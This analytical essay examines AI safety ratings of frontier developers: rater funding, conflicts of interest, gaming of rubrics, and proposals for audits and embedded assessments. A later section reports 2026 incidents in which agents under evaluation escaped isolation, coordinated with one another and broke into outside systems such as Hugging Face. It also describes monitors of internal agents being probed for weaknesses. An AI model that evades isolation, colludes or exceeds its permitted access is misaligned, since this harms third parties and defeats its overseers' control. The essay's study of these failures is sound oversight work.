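OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 to The Midas Project and to Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, is a reviewer for the AI Safety Index. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas that August, one addressed to Encode and one to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin accused OpenAI of legal intimidation.

OpenAI was in a legal dispute with Elon Musk, who opposed its plans to restructure. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, the company wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he had received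 a nearly identical subpoena, which covered his group's communications with journalists.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's case against Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he explained that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Kwon said it was standard for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards. Stein-Perlman had counted OpenAI among the bill's opponents, while Transformer wrote that no individual AI company had openly opposed it.

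Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but is less convincing for the request about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston denied ever speaking to Musk or taking his money, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

The reported requests concern Musk, the restructuring and SB 53, not a grade, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI was retaliating against raters. But they were a burden on small organizations. Encode had three staff members and needed free legal help to avoid a bill that could have reached tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said insurers had turned down The Midas Project because of the news coverage.

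Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign on whistleblowing policies. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Who else uses the ratings

Journalists are the easiest users of the ratings to identify. Axios, TIME, Semafor and others have reported the grades and often asked the companies to comment. There is strong evidence that ratings attract press coverage and make companies respond publicly. There is weak evidence that this coverage changes the companies' safety practices, since none of the replies described above announced a new safeguard.

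Campaigners use the ratings to support specific demands. *Call on AI Companies* cited the AI Safety Index when asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, though it mistakenly included Mistral, which the index didn't yet cover. AIWI also used the institute's data to compare OpenAI's written policy with the practices it had reported. Anthropic's decision to publish a policy suggests that this kind of pressure can work.

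Legislators could use the ratings to find gaps that a law should fill, but there is clearer evidence that laws influence the ratings. For its 2026 edition, the institute gave reviewers summaries of state laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, to help them judge the companies. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on harms from AI companions, which is evidence that officials listen to the institute, though not that they use its grades.

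Job seekers and employees have a practical reason to care about some of the same information. AIWI advises employees who are thinking of reporting a concern to check whether their company has a well-developed public policy, and argues that published policies help people decide where to work. Ratings could plausibly affect recruitment this way, but this isn't evidence that candidates have turned down jobs because of them.

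The argument that investors push developers to respond to ratings rests mainly on evidence from other industries, where ratings have worked best when companies depended on people who cared about the results. The best evidence that corporate buyers do the same is indirect. Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on the Transparency Index. Their customers may have demanded more information, but they could have done so in contract negotiations without looking at a rating.

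## Independence, legitimacy and gaming

A poor grade puts more pressure on a company if people trust the rater. Alaga and colleagues expected grades to improve safety frameworks, especially if the grades were public and people saw them as legitimate. A company can try to dismiss its grade by attacking the rater's backers or idea of safety, or it can look for ways to raise the grade without becoming safer.

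### Who pays the raters

The Future of Life Institute takes no money from big technology companies, companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or governments. According to the institute's *Finances*, its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021 and has no role in its decisions. Part of the gift serves as an endowment, and the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 with only limited fundraising. These reserves let it keep publishing the index without having to please a company or a new donor.

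Elon Musk provided seed money for a grant program shortly after the institute was founded in 2014. His company xAI nevertheless got an F in the latest edition.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a more awkward connection. He has sat on the institute's five-member board since it began and has donated to it. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that he had led its $124 million funding round. Tallinn also funds other raters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the grants that its evaluators recommended from his money in 2025, including these:

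| Recipient | Connection to the ratings | Amount recommended | Part that depends on matching donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the grading rubric | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| METR | Compares frameworks | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Encode | Founded by index reviewer Sneha Revanur | $516,000 | None |
| AI Lab Watch | Scored seven companies | $371,000 | None |
| SaferAI | Scores frameworks | $311,000 | $111,000 |
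| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Directed by index reviewer Robert Trager | $311,000 | None |

These six recommendations total $2.8 million, about 8% of the round. Recipients may not have received all of it. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without funding, and Zvi Mowshowitz later wrote that he wasn't accepting any. Mowshowitz was one of the evaluators, as was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the Leverhulme Centre's early scorecard. People in this small field often fund, assess and cite one another.

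Anthropic came first in the institute's index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. One of its early investors partly funds these raters, but there is little evidence that this makes them go easy on the company. Stanford's researchers, who aren't on the fund's list, ranked Anthropic a close second on the White House pledges. The index's reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks throughout the industry, and SaferAI gave it only 34%. Still, the shared funder is another reason not to treat the three first places as fully independent opinions.

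### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its safety framework, then ranked G42 third of twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues disclose the help in a one-sentence footnote, without saying whether G42 paid for it or whether any of the graders had provided it.

G42 ranks third because of its governance score of 38%. It averages about 20% on the other three parts of the rating, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which both average 23%. Its governance score would have to fall by 12 points for its overall score to match Meta's. Cutting one of its decision-making marks from 90% to 50% would lower the governance score by only 2.5 points, so slightly generous grading wouldn't explain the result.

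A likelier explanation is that SaferAI advised G42 to adopt practices that earn points under its own criteria. That would raise G42's score without favoritism in the scoring, but it would give companies the rater advises an advantage over others. The EU now requires ESG raters to keep their consulting work in a separate legal entity because of conflicts like this. SaferAI's main safeguard is its published reasoning, which lets a competitor check whether it got less credit than G42 for similar wording.

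SaferAI also tries to shape the rules. It has a head of policy, according to the charitable funding site Manifund. Its founder is a technical expert at international and European standards bodies, according to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*. This gives SaferAI expertise in what a formal standard requires, but an interest in seeing its own approach adopted.

### Campaigners and reviewers

The Future of Life Institute is openly an advocacy group. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute could spend up to $8 million rallying Americans in support of AI regulation, starting in five states, compared with the $5.8 million it spent on all media and outreach in 2025. One of the index's indicators assesses how companies engage with AI safety laws, so a company that lobbies against a bill can lose marks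 from an organization that campaigns for such bills.

AIWI, which was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, also helped the institute research the quality of those policies.

The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. This criterion may exclude people with financial ties to the companies, but it doesn't exclude people with strong public positions or ties to other raters. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Trager also works for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* with 28 other people, including SaferAI's Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray. Four months later, he joined a panel that grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators. Co-authorship in such a large group is a weak tie, but it makes him less likely to bring a fresh perspective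 to those indicators.

Revanur has the most obvious reason for a grievance. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in August 2025, and the panel she sits on has graded OpenAI twice since then. OpenAI's score rose the first time and barely changed the second. If four reviewers had graded every domain in Summer 2026 and one had marked OpenAI a full letter too low in each, correcting those marks would raise OpenAI's total by 0.25 points, from 2.28 to 2.53, still below Anthropic's 2.66.

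Averaging the reviewers' grades limits what one biased reviewer could do, though it wouldn't correct a bias that most of the panel shared. The institute publishes its evidence, its grading scales and the companies' survey answers, so outsiders can judge whether a grade is reasonable. They can't check whether a particular reviewer is consistently hard on one company, because each reviewer's grades are confidential.

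### Whose idea of risk?

Even an unbiased rater has to decide which dangers matter. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least 10,000 people or cost at least $100 billion, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides, the harm would fall far below this threshold.

Cohere directly challenges the raters' priorities in its framework. It leaves out risks from autonomous and self-replicating models because it considers the research on them immature, "often lacking clear theoretical threat models". SaferAI gave Cohere the lowest total of any company, and no more than 10% for justifying which risks it excluded. Cohere's argument has an obvious weakness, since poor evidence about a danger is also a reason to watch for it. But Cohere got almost no credit for giving a reason, which most companies did not do.

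The AI Safety Index devotes one of its six domains to existential safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject, but considers planning for it a pressing need. The institute's decision to include the domain lowers the leading companies' scores but doesn't change the order of the top four. Without it, Anthropic's total would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, and its grade from C+ to B-.

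### Two contested indicators

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing depend on a company's dealings with the institute itself. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organized. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

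Reviewers choose their own weights, but if all ten indicators count equally, each makes up a sixtieth of the total score:

One indicator: 4.3 ÷ (10 × 6) = 0.07 points

Both indicators: 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 points

This is the most a company could gain by going from an F to an A+ on both indicators. They can't explain the order of the top four companies, because all four answered the survey and none of their leaders endorsed the statement. They could matter lower in the ranking, where full credit for answering the survey would raise xAI's score from 0.65 to 0.72 and its grade from F to D-. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. But both companies got a D for information sharing, so reviewers evidently didn't give Z.ai much of an advantage.

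The survey indicator at least encourages companies to disclose information. The superintelligence indicator is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing, because a company could be completely open about its models and still believe that a ban is unworkable. Anthropic may be unable to earn the credit whatever its leaders believe. When the institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, co-founder Jack Clark said that Anthropic didn't sign petitions as a matter of policy, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. Z.ai shows how little that commitment may involve, since it had no published safety framework and failed the risk assessment domain.

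### Present harms and the case for the standard

One reviewer on the index's own panel complained that the definition of dangerous capabilities was too narrow and that nobody discussed how risks were chosen. The reviewer called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". This criticism also applies to the index, whose examples of dangerous capabilities are cyberattacks, autonomous replication and influence operations.

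Giving more weight to the current harms domain wouldn't satisfy this reviewer. Doubling its weight would leave the top four companies in the same order, because the domain still relies heavily on benchmarks. The institute would need better evidence of how often products hurt people. It says it intends to cover more harms that are hard to measure.

The institute can defend its standard better by citing the law than by citing its absolute grading scale, since someone still had to decide what deserves an A. It shows reviewers how its indicators relate to the EU's Code of Practice and to laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's Code asks developers to report their system prompts and how they intend their models to behave, and the index has indicators for both. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or injury within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York,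 so lawmakers there share the institute's concern about losing control of AI. But none of these laws requires a company to answer the institute's survey or support a ban on superintelligence, and the institute tells reviewers to treat the legal material as context rather than a rubric.

SaferAI can cite established practice in other industries and a 2023 survey of experts that found broad support for many of the practices in its criteria, but it chose the weights itself.

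The institute also tries to make its panel diverse. The reviewers work in China, Britain, Canada and the United States, and include computer scientists and governance specialists. They are less diverse on the disputed question of whether AI poses extreme risks. Several have spent years warning about those risks, and none of their biographies in the index describes someone who doubts them. A panel that included a specialist in child safety or consumer protection would have a better claim to represent the public's concerns.

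### Copying the rubric

A company games a rating if it changes something to raise its score without becoming safer. Proving this requires evidence of the company's motive as well as of the change. The cases below show that a company can earn credit with little effort, but not that any company set out to do so.

The simplest way to game a rating would be to copy the wording the rater wants to read. METR (2025) offers example wording for a safety framework as an editable document and has released it into the public domain. SaferAI suggests an improvement for every mark it gives. Both are trying to help companies write better policies, but a company could copy the text into its policy without following it.

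SaferAI's rating is the most vulnerable to gaming because it checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. Risk tolerance, for example, makes up 8.75% of the total score, and every company got less than a quarter of the available marks for it. A company could get full marks by copying a convincing enough set of numbers and justifications, even if nobody there knew how to estimate the probabilities. That would add more than 6.5 percentage points to its score, over a third of the median company's total.

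SaferAI makes copying harder by requiring company-specific details, such as who is responsible for each risk. Alaga and colleagues' rubric is harder to game this way, because copied wording alone can't earn a high grade for credibility or compliance. The AI Safety Index's reviewers can also disregard boilerplate. California's SB 53 makes copying legally risky, because a large developer must comply with its published framework even if it copied the text.

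G42 comes closest to a real example of gaming, since its framework reflects advice from the rater, SaferAI. But this isn't evidence of gaming, because G42 may be following the framework, in which case the advice had its intended effect.

### Publishing more pages

A company could also publish so much that graders find something to reward under every heading. Raters that consider many kinds of documents are the most vulnerable to this. SaferAI narrowed the range of documents it considers in 2025, partly to avoid favoring companies that publish more. AI Lab Watch gave credit for published research, and the AI Safety Index still does.

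The index's reviewers are volunteers, and the Summer 2026 grading sheets alone run to 85 pages, so reviewers have little time to check whether a long report contains strong evidence. The institute's staff help by sorting the material by indicator, which lets reviewers see the relevant facts side by side. Reviewers can also penalize a long document for its gaps. For example, they criticized Meta for leaving manipulation out of its tests, even though its safety report was much more detailed than the previous one.

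The Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards disclosure itself, but its scoring is yes-or-no, so a second page on the same subject earns a company nothing more. Careful presentation may have helped IBM get its high score, but IBM also disclosed real information.

### Promises nobody can check

Promises about a company's internal practices are the hardest for a rater to test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. SaferAI takes those commitments at face value. A promise of outside auditing can raise a company's score, but the company could still choose an auditor without enough expertise or independence.

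The AI Safety Index also uses survey answers that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, can't verify. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had fully implemented most of the policies in their frameworks, while the index lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress. A company that describes its progress cautiously could therefore look worse than one that exaggerates. The institute's questions about financial ties between companies and their outside testers make some claims easier to assess, but only an auditor with access to the company could check most of them.

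Raters may also give too much credit for a promise that outsiders can check. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and in June SaferAI gave the company 31% for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Google DeepMind. In July, xAI released Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, report that the model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. In August, xAI published a final framework without those thresholds.

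The Seoul deadline alone can explain the draft, so xAI need not have written the thresholds to impress raters. But SaferAI scores only the text of a framework, so xAI lost no marks for releasing a model that exceeded the company's own thresholds.

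## Whether the scores reflect what companies do

Outside raters mostly see documents, which may not match what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI may therefore overrate a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them, and underrate one that takes strong precautions but writes little about them. They add that outsiders can't tell which is happening without an independent audit.

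### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. xAI published its first model card more than a month later, together with the final version of its framework, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

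Neither SaferAI's ratings nor the AI Safety Index recorded the lapse at the time. The missing card is good evidence that xAI broke a promise to publish, but weaker evidence about its testing, because outsiders couldn't tell in July whether xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private, or hadn't run the tests. xAI later changed its practice, and in April 2026 it released *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control and the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

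### Security work that nobody can see

Security is where a company is most likely to do more than it discloses, because explaining exactly how it protects its model weights would help people steal them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this kind of reason for not publishing everything relevant to safety, along with the need to protect commercial secrets about computing power and training.

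Since the Future of Life Institute can't see what companies spend on protecting their weights, it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company could test its model's hacking ability thoroughly and still protect the model badly.

Companies also have a legal reason to commit to less in writing than they do in practice. California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks, so each extra commitment adds some risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that frameworks exist to create this kind of accountability.

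Some low scores may be due to undisclosed security work, especially at a company as experienced as Google. But a company with weak security has just as much reason to keep quiet, so the possibility of undisclosed work doesn't excuse a low score.

### The incidents of 2026

In the Summer 2026 index, published in July, the institute called OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. That month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

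OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The two companies with the highest overall grades had therefore both lost control of tests, but this doesn't refute the ratings. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's first two incidents happened earlier, in January and April, but reviewers couldn't have considered any of its four because Anthropic didn't yet know about them. It found three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, but that search missed the January incident, which it discovered later. The two affected organizations it had reached by July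 30 hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as these four.

Companies that run more tests also have more chances for one to go wrong. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Suppose another company had the same chance of an incident in each run but ran only 5,000 tests:

Chance of no incidents = (1 − 1/47,000)^5,000 ≈ 90%

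That company would probably have a clean record without being any more careful. The calculation is rough, since runs of the same flawed test can fail together, but it shows a problem with comparing incidents and grades. The index gives credit for testing, so extensive testing could both raise a company's grade and produce more incidents.

Incidents also become visible only if a company looks for them and publishes what it finds, so a company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report.

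The risk assessment grade concerns how well a company looks for dangerous abilities, not how securely it isolates its tests. The indicator closest to test isolation covers monitoring and controlling models during internal use. It belongs to the existential safety domain, where OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+.

The incidents raise a more serious doubt about whether the tests predict how models will behave. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. If such tests don't predict behaviour, running many of them is weaker evidence of safety than a high grade suggests. Four incidents at one company can't show how often the tests fail, but they give reviewers a reason to ask whether a company's earlier tests predicted later problems.

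### What a fair test would need

To find out whether companies with better grades have fewer serious incidents, a researcher would need the following from every rated company, including those with an F:

- incidents that happened after reviewers had fixed the grades;
- evidence that each company had searched its records equally thoroughly;
- the number of test runs and the amount of internal use, to turn counts into rates;
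- enough detail to judge how severe each incident was.

Raters have almost none of this. The Decoder reports that METR wants even more to thoroughly investigate a single incident: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and automated searches of training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred.

Even with perfect data, nine companies would be a very small sample. Two unrelated rankings of nine companies have about a 5% chance of correlating at 0.6 or higher. No public record of AI incidents is comparable to the pollution data that researchers used to check KLD's environmental ratings.

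Raters could already run a narrower test by recording, for each new model, whether the company published the results it had promised and how late they were. xAI would have failed this test on the day it released Grok 4. The test would measure how reliably companies keep promises that outsiders can check, but not whether they keep promises about internal monitoring or security.

### Frontier AI auditing

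Checking those promises requires looking inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Its many co-authors include Robert Trager, who later joined the AI Safety Index's panel, and two of the SaferAI researchers who scored the frameworks.

An auditor could interview staff and examine a model's internals, records of its training and of the company's decisions, and how the company divides its computing power. When SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for no longer naming its internal councils, it couldn't tell whether the councils still met, but an auditor could check by asking for the minutes.

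Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
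| 3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Even a level 2 audit could therefore miss determined deception. Its findings could also go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

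Companies may object that auditors could leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already open their books to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Capture is harder to prevent. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They don't settle who should pay auditors, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company.

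Developers have tried parts of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. The companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

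### Embedded assessments

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed more continuous scrutiny. Evaluators would work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They would first examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development.

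A scorecard can record a company's promise to monitor its agents, but an assessor embedded in the company can test the monitoring by trying to get a harmful action past it and seeing whether anyone responds to the alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The AI Safety Index's indicator for outside testing before release would miss such a problem for the same reason.

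The first trial suggests that access can reveal things a company doesn't know about itself. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about.

The second trial followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. They still couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

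#### Secrecy and capture

Assessors working on a company's premises may see secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. Companies may also fear that assessors will uncover something embarrassing or illegal. Charnock and colleagues would let a company redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Assessors would then disclose whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

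METR agreed to broader terms with OpenAI, which could redact almost any non-public information. METR reported that, apart from the removals it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR took no payment for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges in its report that it worried a critical report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stands by its findings. Any assessor who needs an invitation faces the same pressure, even if unpaid, while a rater who uses only public documents doesn't need a company's permission.

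#### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay can protect the public if the problem is a security flaw, but it also lets a company announce the problem and its fix together.

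Anthropic began giving a METR team access in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR had separately agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

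OpenAI announced its own pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It chose four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
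- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot doesn't provide the access that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of its independence.

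Under one of the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees are often the best source on whether a company follows its own rules, so this term gives OpenAI some control over the evidence. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

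In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. The assessments also depend on companies agreeing to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have hosted the trials so far, already lead most of the ratings. Elon Musk has signalled general support for the idea on behalf of xAI, but xAI didn't answer the institute's latest survey. Neither did DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, so for these companies outsiders still have to rely on published documents, news reports and tests of the models.
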